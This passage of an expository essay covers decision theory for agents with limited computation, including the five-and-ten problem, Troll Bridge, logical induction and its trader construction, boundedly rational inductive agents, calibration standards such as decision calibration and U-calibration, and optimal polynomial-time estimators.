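Demski replies that if the agent stops because it has seen the argument, it has stopped too late. If it stops early enough to miss such a short proof, its other probabilities will not have had time to become sensible. And an agent that wrongly decides that a thought is harmful cannot discover its mistake. Going back can also fail. Suppose someone rewards one action and punishes all the others, but only if the agent realises this. An agent that realises it and then erases the knowledge no longer knows which action to take, and is punished anyway.

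A cruder form of the remedy suits a limited reasoner better. The designers can hide the agent's code from the reasoner and let it examine only what world() does with each possible action. In the five-and-ten problem, the reasoner then immediately finds the values 5 and 10. For the earlier choice that depended on whether N is prime, the agent asks how likely N is to be prime and computes the value of both actions from the answer, without asking a conditional question about itself. This works whenever the rest of the world doesn't depend on how the agent reasons.

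This shortcut fails when the world contains a differently written copy of the agent, as Nesov's example of agent2() showed. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar shortcut, in which the agent studies what would follow for any program that took a given action. He grants that it would give the right values in his model, but he does not use it because he wants to understand agents that can recognise their own copies by deduction.

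### Reading P_Y another way

The notation in Dai's formula suggests another remedy. The formula has a separate distribution P_Y for each output Y, so P_Y could describe what *would* happen if the agent returned Y, instead of being obtained by conditioning a single distribution on the agent returning Y. The agent would then not have to divide by a small number or treat its action as evidence about cosmic rays. But this remedy requires a method for computing what would happen.

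The best-known answer is causal decision theory. The designers draw a graph of what causes what, cut the links that lead into the agent's action, set the action by hand, and follow the effects. This gives the right result for the cosmic ray, since going right does not damage any circuits. Soares and Fallenstein object that it fails when two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If the other agent cooperates with probability *p* whatever this one does, the expected payoff is 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 each, although they were bound to make the same choice and would have got 2 each by cooperating. Cutting the links discards the logical connection between the two agents, which Dai's design was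 meant to use.

Scott Garrabrant conjectured that the length of proofs could separate real consequences from spurious ones. He proposed that if there is a short proof that taking action 1 implies a result, and only a much longer proof that it implies the opposite, then the first result would happen if the agent took action 1. Eisenstat refuted this in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, the forerunner of Troll Bridge. In his example, action 2 is worth 5, while action 1 is worth 10 if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they are not. The agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that action 1 yields 10. It cannot find one, because it would then take action 1, and the axioms would prove their own consistency. Yet there is a short proof that action 1 yields 0, so the conjecture implies that taking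 action 1 would make arithmetic inconsistent.

Eisenstat attributes the problem to the direction of the short proof, which infers from the action that the agent's search must have succeeded, even though the search causes the action. In a causal graph one would cut that link, but he knows of no equivalent operation for logic. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* offered a repaired conjecture, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well. *Counterfactual Induction* builds the idea into a variant of logical induction that gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but it has to replace probability distributions with a more general kind of assignment.

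Demski himself prefers that the agent learn from experience what each action leads to, and he defends this view in the discussion of Troll Bridge. The agent's expectations about an action must match what happens when it takes that action, but they need not agree with everything it can prove about cases where it doesn't. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges could then expect 10 from the next one, despite a proof of T. A commenter worried about an agent that keeps an expectation its own axioms contradict. Demski accepts this contradiction because an agent whose expectations follow every provable implication will refuse to cross.

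This drawback seems acceptable for an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice. But the agent in Newcomb's problem also learned from experience, and it ended up with $51,000 a round. An agent considering an action that neither it nor anything like it has tried has no record to learn from, only probability answers like the 0.0001 and the 0.0009.

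## Answers that improve with time: logical induction and bounded inductive rationality

A reasoner that answers once and stops is bound to be wrong about some program, such as contrary(), which does the opposite of whatever the reasoner predicts. If the reasoner keeps computing, it can correct such mistakes later and learn from patterns in them. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) built their theory of logical induction on this idea. Their reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences on day 1 and revises them every day after that. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies similar ideas directly to choices, so its agent doesn't need probabilities for sentences.

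### Prices and traders

In logical induction, a slow deductive process publishes theorems and never withdraws one. By day *n* it has published a finite set of them. For example, this set could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most *n* characters.

The reasoner's probabilities serve as prices. If it gives a sentence a probability of 0.75 on some day, anyone can buy or sell shares in that sentence for 75 cents that day. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

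A trader is a program that reads the prices up to and including day *n* and then places orders. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it takes to produce its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. One simple trader compares the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. It profits from any difference, whatever A means.

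Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares before anyone has settled the sentences by considering every assignment of true and false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Each assignment gives the trader's holdings a value. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

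If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the theorem appeared, the trader's possible losses would stop growing and it would gain 50 cents a day, so these prices fail the criterion.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose that "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process publishes "A or B", every remaining assignment makes at least one of the two true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

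The criterion weakens the ban on sure losses, as Hacking wanted. A reasoner violates the criterion only if its losses to some bookmaker that is a fast program grow without limit.

### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

The prices on a given day must take account of the trades, but the trades depend on the prices. If a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, the trader would trade at every price. The theory therefore requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that goes from buying to selling as the price rises must pass through a price at which it does neither.

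With several traders, the reasoner looks for prices at which their orders cancel. Suppose one trader wants to buy 0.8 − *p* shares of a sentence at price *p* and another wants to buy 0.3 − *p*, where a negative number means selling. If the first trader's orders count three times as much as the second's, they cancel at a price of $0.675. When there are many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the combined trader makes no trades except buying at $1 or selling at $0.

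The full construction has four steps.

1. List all the efficiently computable traders. The list is infinite, but trader *k* joins only on day *k*, so there are finitely many on any day.
2. Make a version of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. Each version scales down any order that could take its losses beyond its budget.
3. Combine all the versions into one "trading firm", giving trader *k* with budget *b* a weight of 2^−(*k*+*b*).
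4. Choose the prices for day *n* so that the firm's orders that day gain at most 2^−*n* dollars, whichever sentences are true.

The firm's gains over all time are then less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. Its members' weighted losses can never exceed $2, because all the budgets multiplied by their weights add up to $2. If some trader could exploit the market, a version of it with a large enough budget could too. That version's weighted gains would eventually pass $3, putting the firm more than $1 ahead, which is impossible. So no efficiently computable trader exploits these prices.

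### What the criterion guarantees

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limits of the prices form a coherent assignment in which every theorem has probability 1. No program can compute such an assignment, as contrary() showed, but a program can approach it, though it cannot compute how close it is. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, the limit of its price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, the next for 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but the possible value of its shares would grow without limit.

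The reasoner can become confident in theorems before the deductive process proves them. Coherence in the limit would be of little use without this ability. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose, for example, that a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. For large *n*, the reasoner is nearly certain by day *n* that the output for input *n* will be one of the three, although the deductive process may need millions more days to run the program. If the price kept falling below 0.99, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and gain at least a cent.

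The same holds for relations between sentences. If exactly one of several sentences is true in each round, their prices on day *n* approach a total of 1. The reasoner that gave 0.7 to "N is prime" and 0.5 to "N has a divisor other than 1 and itself" could not keep making that mistake on number after number, because a trader would sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and pay out only $1 once the answer was known. Fast tests for primality also exist, so a trader could run one, and the price of "the *n*th number on the list is prime" on day *n* would end up close to 1 if the number is prime and close to 0 if it is not.

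Garrabrant and colleagues compare an earlier and weaker standard, inductive coherence, which has three conditions:

- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each sentence in a quickly written sequence provably implies the next, the probability given to the *n*th sentence on day *n* converges.
- For quickly written triples in which exactly one sentence is provably true, the three probabilities approach a total of 1.

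These conditions are enough for coherence in the limit, and every logical inductor meets them. But they do not determine what the reasoner should answer when it has no proof and no useful relation to other sentences to rely on.

### Distant digits of pi

One in ten seems a sensible probability that a distant digit of pi is a 7, though Yuan notes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) that nobody has proved each digit appears a tenth of the time in the long run.

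Let the sentence for day *n* be "the 2ⁿ-th digit of pi is a 7". This sentence is quick to write down, but by day 50 it concerns a digit more than a quadrillion places along. Suppose that no efficiently computable rule, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out an infinite selection of these sentences that are true with a frequency other than one in ten. Then the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches 0.1 as *n* grows. After day *n*, that sentence's price stays near 0.1 until the reasoner learns more about the digit, and eventually it goes to 0 or 1.

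If the price stayed at 15 cents instead, a trader could sell a share each time and gain an average of 5 cents. The trader in the proof never has more than one share's worth of unsettled bets, which keeps its risk small but makes it slow. If the deductive process takes about 2ⁿ days to settle the sentence from day *n*, a trader that bets a full share on day 10 can bet again around day 1,000, and then not until about day 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The price still has to approach 10 cents, but this trader has very little effect on it on any timescale that matters to people.

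The Benford test, an earlier standard from Garrabrant and others, concerned the same kind of ignorance. About 30.1% of powers of 3 begin with the digit 1, so an algorithm should assign a probability of about 0.301 that an unimaginably large power of 3 does. An algorithm passed if its answers approached this number along a particular sequence of such powers. Logical induction extends the requirement to every sequence that fast programs cannot distinguish from a random one.

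### Calibration and trust in later answers

A reasoner is calibrated if 80 per cent of the statements to which it gives probability 0.8 are true. For a logical inductor, take any quickly written sequence of sentences that the axioms settle, and look at the days when the price of that day's sentence was between, say, 0.79 and 0.81. If there are infinitely many such days and the share of true sentences among them converges, it converges to a number in that range. If the share does not converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to the range infinitely often. (The precise theorem gives less weight to prices near the ends of the range, because traders must react continuously.)

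In the second case, the probabilities can look badly wrong for long periods. Suppose the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a distant digit of pi decides whether the sentences in a group are all true or all false. A reasoner that cannot predict the digit should give each sentence probability 0.5. But at the end of any large group, that group makes up about 90 per cent of all the sentences so far, so the share of true sentences is either at least 90 per cent or at most 10 per cent. The average error is sure to vanish only if a fast program can find out how earlier predictions turned out before the reasoner has to make the next one.

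A logical inductor can also assign prices to sentences about its own prices. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 0.5, its price that day approaches 0.5 as *n* grows. That price is as wrong as any answer about contrary() must be, but the reasoner can correct it the next day. In the long run, no fast program can profit by guessing which of these sentences will turn out true.

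Today's price also approaches today's expectation of the price on any later day that is quick enough to compute. A reasoner that expects to give a sentence 0.9 next month should already give it about 0.9. Another theorem concerns what the reasoner would think now if it learned what it would later believe. Let A be the *n*th sentence in a quickly written sequence, and let *w* be 1 if the later price of A is clearly above *p*, 0 if it is not above *p*, and something in between if it is only just above. Let [A] be 1 if A is true and 0 if not. Then, by the prices on day *n*,

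E([A] × *w*) ≥ *p* × E(*w*)

apart from an error that vanishes as *n* grows. Roughly, if the reasoner learned that it would later be more than 95 per cent sure of A, it would now give A at least 0.95. This bears on Christiano's puzzle from 2011, because the reasoner can trust its later confidence in A without believing A now. It may simply not expect to become confident.

### What an agent can use today

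*Math for AI safety* presents logical induction as one way to avoid FairBot's all-or-nothing reliance on proofs. An agent could instead look up the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "the opponent will cooperate" while the search for a proof continues. This leaves open how good that probability is when the agent has to choose.

The criterion gives no guarantee for any single day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on finitely many days. One could set every price to 0 on day 23, including the prices of both A and "not A", and the sequence would still meet the criterion, but an agent that had to act that day would have no usable probabilities.

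The construction itself has no step that spoils a day's prices. Its weights limit how much any trader can gain from mistakes in the prices, but the limits are huge. Suppose the trader that would correct some error is number 100 on the list and always risks less than $1. Its version with a $1 budget has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰¹, so the firm's accounts limit its gains to 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars, or about $7.6 × 10³⁰. At 5 cents a day, it could profit from the error for more than 10³² days. The prices might improve much sooner, but this argument doesn't show that they will. It also doesn't limit how late the last serious mistake can occur.

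Computing the prices is also extremely slow. Each day the algorithm tries lists of prices until it finds one that works. For each list it checks the firm's gains under every combination of true and false for the sentences traded. A hundred sentences have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and the firm trades in more and more sentences as new traders join. Garrabrant and colleagues write that the algorithm has "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". They did not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can run but which has influenced practical methods.

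The guarantees also concern sequences, while an agent usually has to decide about one sentence. To choose correctly between a sure 60 and a gamble that pays 100 if N is prime, the agent needs the price of "N is prime" to be on the correct side of 0.6 by its deadline, but the theory does not establish when that will happen. The agent also cannot make the reasoner concentrate on the sentences that matter to its decision, because a logical inductor works on whatever its traders trade in.

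The theory does not establish an upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do, and it gives no usable estimate of how much computation a given task needs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies both gaps as targets for research.

### Better probabilities do not settle the choice

Even if someone found a fast logical inductor with excellent prices, an agent could choose badly by using those prices in Christiano's rule, which needs the probability of each utility given each action. Oesterheld and colleagues considered building a theory of choice this way and concluded that it fails because it is hard to say what would follow from actions the agent does not take. They credit the point to Garrabrant.

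The theorems above show why better prices are not enough. If the agent never takes action *b* in a sequence of similar choices, the prices of "the agent takes *b*" and "the agent takes *b* and the result is good" on the day of each choice both approach 0. Both prices are then nearly correct, but their ratio, the conditional probability of a good result given *b*, can stay at 0.1 or 0.9, or keep changing. Traders cannot correct a bad ratio by waiting to see the outcome of *b*, because the agent never takes it.

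One might hope to extend the success of logical induction from probabilities to choices. The theory started from an argument that incoherent probabilities lead to a sure loss, and ruled out only the losses that a fast program could bring about. Similar arguments support expected utility. For instance, someone who prefers K to L, L to M and M to K will pay a little for each swap and end up where she started, with less money. A theory of choice for limited agents might require only that no fast program can lead the agent through such a cycle of trades.

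I think this analogy breaks down at the point where the agent needs help.

It would produce an agent that has orderly preferences between worlds but still does not know which world each of its actions leads to. The agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong in this way, even though it preferred ten dollars to five.

However, the usual arguments for expected utility and for the laws of probability depend on each other. The sure-loss argument for the laws of probability assumes that the agent bets by expected utility, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for expected utility assumes that the chances obey the laws of probability. An argument that justified both together, for an agent with limited computation, might lead to a more general theory of choice. Until someone works out such a theory, an agent with good prices still needs some other way to judge the actions it does not take.

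### Choosing without a distribution

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving undefined what an untaken action would have yielded. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it picks one of a finite set of options, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent learns from hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for it. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate, the agent counts as rejecting it in that round. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the total reward received in its tests minus the total reward it promised in them.

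A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** The average of its estimates minus its rewards is, in the long run, at most 0.
- **Coverage.** For each hypothesis in a chosen class, either the agent rejects it only finitely often, or the hypothesis's record falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

The class might contain every rule that a program can compute within a certain time. In effect, if a rule predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent may ignore it only if the rewards from following it have repeatedly fallen short of its predictions.

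Suppose that in round *t* the agent can take a sure reward *x* or bet on the 2^*t*-th binary digit of pi, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The amount *x* varies from round to round. Following the hypothesis "take *x*, and expect *x*" always earns exactly *x*, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least *x*. The hypothesis "bet on the digit, and expect 0.49" earns about 0.5 per test if the agent cannot predict the digits, so its record rises and the agent must eventually stop rejecting it too. The same is true if the hypothesis promises 0.499 or 0.4999. The agent's estimate therefore approaches at least 0.5 or *x*, whichever is higher, and since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn that much on average. It can do so only by betting on the digit in almost all the rounds where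 *x* is below 0.5 and taking *x* in almost all the rounds where *x* is above 0.5. The agent ends up acting as if it gave the digit a probability of one half, without storing any such probability.

### What the agent is sure to earn

The first main theorem about rewards covers options with guaranteed rewards. Suppose that in each round a fast program can identify an option and a reward that the option is sure to yield if the agent takes it. Then the agent's long-run average reward will be at least the average of those guaranteed rewards. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, with the rewards scaled to 0.5 and 1, the agent therefore takes the ten dollars in almost every round. A proof that taking the ten dollars would yield nothing doesn't change this, because the agent gets the promised reward whenever it tests the hypothesis that recommends taking them.

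The agent also copes with an offer designed to contradict it. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this decision, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its code would know its own choice and see that the option it didn't choose was better. The BRIA learns to take the 0.5 in almost every round and to expect 0.5. Standard theories of learning would count this as a failure, because the second option seems to have been worth 1 each time the agent took the first. These theories usually require the average shortfall from the best fixed rule to shrink to zero, which no deterministic agent can achieve here. Oesterheld and colleagues reject that requirement, since an agent may have to give up actual reward to reduce the shortfall.

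In Newcomb's problem, a BRIA learns to take only the second box. The agent that explored with its own coin tosses learned to take both boxes, because its copy in the predictor tossed different coins. A BRIA can run its tests without randomness. An exact copy then runs the same tests, so taking only the second box pays a million every time.

A second theorem extends the pi example. Suppose an option's rewards look random to programs with enough computing time, and a fast program can calculate the rewards' averages. Then the agent will earn at least those averages in the long run.

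When two BRIAs play a game against each other, each earns at least what it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than this minimum, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern as close to it as one likes. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, the minimum is 1. Two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate, even though each chooses actions only for their reward in the current round, but another pair can end up with barely more than 1 each. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't answer Christiano's question about what would make cooperation provable.

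*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a different approach to agents that predict one another. It proves that there is an oracle, an idealised device, whose answers match what a predictor using that same oracle would compute. Like the prices of a logical inductor, the oracle's answers come from a fixed-point argument, but a limited reasoner would still need a way to compute them.

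### The auction and its costs

A BRIA can be built as an auction. In each round, hypotheses bid for control of the agent, and none may bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, which becomes the agent's estimate. The agent then follows that bidder's recommendation, and the bidder receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so even one with a bad record can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The total allowance per round, across all hypotheses, shrinks towards 0.

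Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, for example, an allowance of 1/(*n* × *i*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance, so after 1,000 rounds its estimates are at most about 0.012 too high on average. The criterion for logical inductors gives no such guarantee for a definite time. But the tenth hypothesis on the list would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save 0.5 from its allowance. If another hypothesis reliably earned and bid 0.5, the agent could keep earning 0.5 per round until then, even if the tenth would have earned it 0.9.

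A larger allowance of 1/(√*n* × *i*²) cuts the wait to about 660 rounds, but raises the limit on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds to about 0.10. The designers have to choose between considering new rules early and keeping a tight limit on overestimates.

The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Except in trivial cases, though, it does need more, because a BRIA that covers every rule computable within a certain time limit cannot run within that limit. The auction takes much less computation than the search for a logical inductor's prices, but the number of rules to consider can still be enormous.

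The theory has limits that matter for a single important choice. Both conditions concern the long run, so the agent may choose badly in any particular round. It learns to maximise only the current reward and ignores how its choice affects later decisions. It must also keep testing any rule that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, however often the rule has failed. If the rule recommends a disastrous action, the agent has to take that action repeatedly, though less and less often. This is tolerable in the theory because no reward is below 0 and there is always another round, but in practice a single disastrous action may leave the agent unable to choose again.

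A BRIA's estimates also need not be coherent in the way probabilities are, because the agent estimates only the reward of the option it takes. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor by adding randomness or something like it. Such an agent would have both probabilities that are coherent in the limit and a tested rule for choosing.

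## When answers can be acted on as if they were true

A BRIA can choose well in the long run without coherent probabilities. An agent that relies on a limited reasoner's probability answers can also do without coherence, if the reasoner is calibrated. Calibration depends on how the answers compare with the facts, not with one another, so the answers don't have to fit a single probability distribution. Logical inductors become calibrated only in the long run. But if a reasoner is already calibrated on the questions the agent faces, how much can the agent rely on its answers?

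### Why calibrated answers are safe to act on

Suppose the agent makes many decisions of the same kind, each about a different statement. An action *a* yields U(*a*, true) if the statement is true and U(*a*, false) if it is false, and the action doesn't affect whether the statement is true.

Consider all the decisions in which the reasoner answered *p*. Since the reasoner is calibrated, a share *p* of these statements are true. If the agent takes action *a* every time, its average utility in this group is therefore

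*p* × U(*a*, true) + (1 − *p*) × U(*a*, false)

The average utility of *a* in the group equals the expected utility that the agent computes for *a* if it treats *p* as the true probability. So the action that looks best to the agent is the one with the highest average utility in the group.

A rule that uses only the answer cannot distinguish between the decisions in the group. If it chose at random each time, its expected average would be a mixture of the averages for the single actions, so it would be no higher than the best of them. The average over all decisions is a weighted average of the group averages, so a rule that does best in every group does best overall. The agent also knows in advance what it will earn on average.

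The proof needs the answers to be calibrated on the decisions the agent makes. If Moriarty knows which statements are false and offers tickets only on those, the agent will lose every time it buys one, however well calibrated the reasoner is on the whole list.

The converse holds too. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states that answers are calibrated if and only if the agent could not gain in any decision by treating some answer as a different number. The most the agent could gain in a decision is what it would gain by replacing each answer with the share of statements that are true when the reasoner gives that answer.

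Hu and Wu proposed measuring miscalibration by the largest such gain over all decisions with utilities between 0 and 1, which they call the calibration decision loss. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) builds on this measure. Suppose a reasoner always answers 0.7 but only half the statements are true. One action has utility 1 if the statement is false and 0 otherwise, and another has utility slightly more than 3/7 if it is true and 0 otherwise. At a probability of 0.7, both have an expected utility of about 0.3, but the second is slightly higher, so the agent takes it. It gets about 0.21 on average, while the first action would have given it 0.5. No decision with utilities in this range would give an average loss of more than about 0.29.

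### Calibrated answers that contradict each other

Suppose that every statement φ on a list has an equivalent statement ψ, and that half the pairs are true. The reasoner answers 0.5 for every φ. For each ψ, it works out the truth and correctly answers 1 or 0. Half the statements given 0.5 are true, all those given 1 are true, and all those given 0 are false. So the reasoner is calibrated in both forms, although its two answers differ by 0.5 for every pair.

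An agent can choose between 60 for certain and a gamble that pays 100 if the statement is true. If it asks about φ, it always takes the 60. If it asks about ψ, it gambles on the true statements, takes the 60 for the rest, and averages 80. Each policy is the best possible for an agent that hears only the answer it asked for. The agent can therefore work out from calibration how to use an answer, but not whether asking differently would get it a more useful one.

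Calibration also doesn't protect the agent from a sure loss. When φ and ψ are both true, an opponent can buy a ticket on φ from the agent for 0.5 and sell the agent a ticket on ψ for 1. The tickets' payoffs cancel, so the opponent keeps 0.5. When both are false, the opponent can sell the agent a ticket on φ for 0.5 and get a ticket on ψ from the agent for nothing, again keeping 0.5.

Making the answers agree can even destroy their calibration. If the reasoner moved both answers to their midpoint, it would answer 0.75 for every true pair and 0.25 for every false one. The answers would be coherent within each pair, but every statement given 0.75 would be true. An agent that used these answers would always take a sure 80 over the gamble, while an agent that used the original answers for ψ would average 90.

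### Calibration only where it changes a choice

Many decisions depend on which of several outcomes occurs. Full calibration then requires that, across the cases where the reasoner gives a particular list of probabilities, the outcomes occur with those frequencies. A reasoner that rounds to the nearest tenth has 11 possible answers to a yes-or-no question, but 92,378 possible lists for ten outcomes and about 20 million for twenty. Checking its calibration requires enough cases of each list it actually gives.

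Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose asking for less. Errors in a prediction matter only if they could change what someone does, so they start from a set of decision makers with known utilities. Their condition, decision calibration, concerns every policy that would be best for some member of the set. For each member, the average utility of each such policy according to the predictions must equal the average utility it really yields. (The decision makers must have the same number of actions to choose from.)

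This is enough to make it safe to act on the predictions. If "best" is the policy that looks best to an agent in the set and "other" is any other policy covered by the condition, then

actual(best) = predicted(best) ≥ predicted(other) = actual(other)

The two equalities are decision calibration, and the inequality holds because the agent chose the policy with the highest predicted utility.

The condition can hold when the predictions are not calibrated. Suppose a reasoner answers 0.7 for half the statements on a list and 0.9 for the other half, and 80 per cent of each half are true. For each statement, an agent chooses between a sure amount and a gamble that pays 100 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. If the sure amount is 60, the agent always gambles, and it gets the average of 80 that it expects. If the sure amount is 95, the agent never gambles, so the answers are also harmless.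 But if the sure amount is 85, the agent gambles when the answer is 0.9 and gets only 80 on average, so it would have done better to ignore the reasoner. In this type of choice, the answers are decision calibrated for sure amounts below 70 or above 90.

Zhao and colleagues show that several older standards are special cases of decision calibration. Confidence calibration only requires that the outcome given the highest probability occurs as often as that probability implies. This is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either name an outcome or accept a fixed loss for saying "I don't know". Full calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for everyone, including people with exponentially many actions. Real decision makers usually have few actions, and for them the number of examples needed grows only as a power of the number of actions and outcomes. Zhao and colleagues'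 algorithm for correcting an existing predictor to this standard improved decisions in tests on pictures of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Decision calibration can require few examples and still be slow to compute. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that it is computationally inefficient even when there are only two actions, so a limited reasoner might have enough data to check itself but not enough time. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) finds that when utilities depend on the outcome in complicated ways, describing them can take many features, and the number of examples needed just to verify decision calibration then grows with the number of features. The number of examples need not grow this way if agents choose the better action with high probability instead of certainty,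 so that their behaviour changes smoothly with the predictions. Logical induction places a similar restriction on its traders.

Full calibration is also sometimes achievable. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) considers a forecaster that makes a series of predictions and sees the outcome after each one. For a fixed level of error, the number of rounds it needs grows only as a power of the number of possible outcomes, but the paper proves that this power must rise as the permitted error shrinks.

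### Forecasts for agents with unknown utilities

A designer who serves many agents, or who does not know what an agent will want, needs answers that work for any utilities, and calibrated answers do. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can achieve calibration in the long run even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. The forecaster has to pick its answers partly at random, because an adversary that predicted every answer could contradict each one, as contrary() does.

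*U-Calibration* (2023) defines a weaker guarantee: no agent that trusts the forecasts should end up much worse off than if it had taken the same action every time. Suppose half the statements get 0.9 and are all true, while the other half get 0.55 and only 40 per cent of them are true. An agent that can take a sure 50 or a gamble paying 100 if the statement is true will gamble every time and average 70. This is better than taking the 50 every time, so the answers meet the guarantee. But the agent would average 75 if it took the 50 whenever it heard 0.55, so an agent that trusts U-calibrated forecasts can still choose badly on particular answers.

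U-calibration is a weaker goal than calibration and can be reached faster. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) reports that, with the best methods then known, the total calibration error over *T* yes-or-no forecasts grew like *T*^(2/3), whereas U-calibration keeps every agent's shortfall to about √*T*. After a million forecasts, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

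The 2024 paper is about achieving low swap regret, a guarantee between the two. An agent has swap regret if it would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it took that action. For instance, an investor might have done better to hold bonds on all the days when he held cash. The paper shows that forecasts can keep swap regret low for every agent without being fully calibrated. An agent could also keep its swap regret low by running a learning algorithm, but it may lack the data and sophistication to do so. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) therefore examines whether agents that trust a public forecaster can do about as well when there are many outcomes.

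### The best answer in limited time

A reasoner could meet all these standards by giving the same answer every time. For example, if 30 per cent of the statements on a list are true, a program that always answers 0.3 is calibrated. What would it mean for a reasoner to give the best possible answers in the time available?

In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) considers questions drawn at random from a known source, each with a definite answer that may take too long to compute. Kosoy defines an estimator as a program that returns a number for each question in polynomial time, a limit similar to the one on traders in logical induction. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has an average squared error lower by more than a vanishing amount.

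An optimal estimator must be nearly calibrated. Suppose it often answered 0.7, but only half of those statements were true. Its average squared error on them would be 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.29. Another program could run the estimator and replace every 0.7 with 0.5, which would lower the error to 0.25 and take hardly any extra time.

The definition also excludes the reasoner that answered 0.5 for φ but knew the truth about ψ, if a fast program can translate φ into ψ. Translating φ first would reduce the squared error from 0.25 to 0. So an optimal estimator can't consistently miss a contradiction that a fast program could find and use to improve the estimator's answers. It can still miss equivalences that take too long to find, which seems the right standard for a reasoner with a time limit.

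Kosoy proves that such estimators exist in some settings and finds many parallels between their answers and ordinary probabilities. But the definition concerns averages over questions from a given source as the questions get longer. An agent with a single question about a particular N would have to decide which source to assign it to, and would not know whether N was long enough for the guarantee to mean much.

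### Inconsistent answers from people

People's probability judgements contradict each other in some regular ways. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) lists three findings from psychology. The probabilities people give to a hypothesis and its opposite add up to about 1, but those they give to three or more hypotheses that cover all the possibilities add up to more than 1. People also give a hypothesis a higher probability when its description lists its parts.

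One explanation is that people judge probabilities from a small sample of imagined cases. In a simple version of this idea, the Bayesian Sampler model, someone imagines *n* cases, counts the *k* in which the event happens, and reports

(*k* + β) / (*n* + 2β)

instead of *k*/*n*. The constant β pulls the report towards one half, which is sensible when the sample is small. With *n* = 10 and β = 1, the reports for an event and its opposite add up to 12/12 = 1 on average. The reports for three exclusive possibilities add up to 13/12, because each of them gets its own +1.

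The model also predicts how much someone's answers vary when they judge the same event repeatedly. The spread should be largest for events with probabilities near 0.5 and smaller towards 0 and 1, because samples of very likely or very unlikely events nearly all look the same. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people's judgements follow this pattern. The +1 does not explain why people judge a hypothesis more probable when its parts are listed, but the list may bring more cases to mind.

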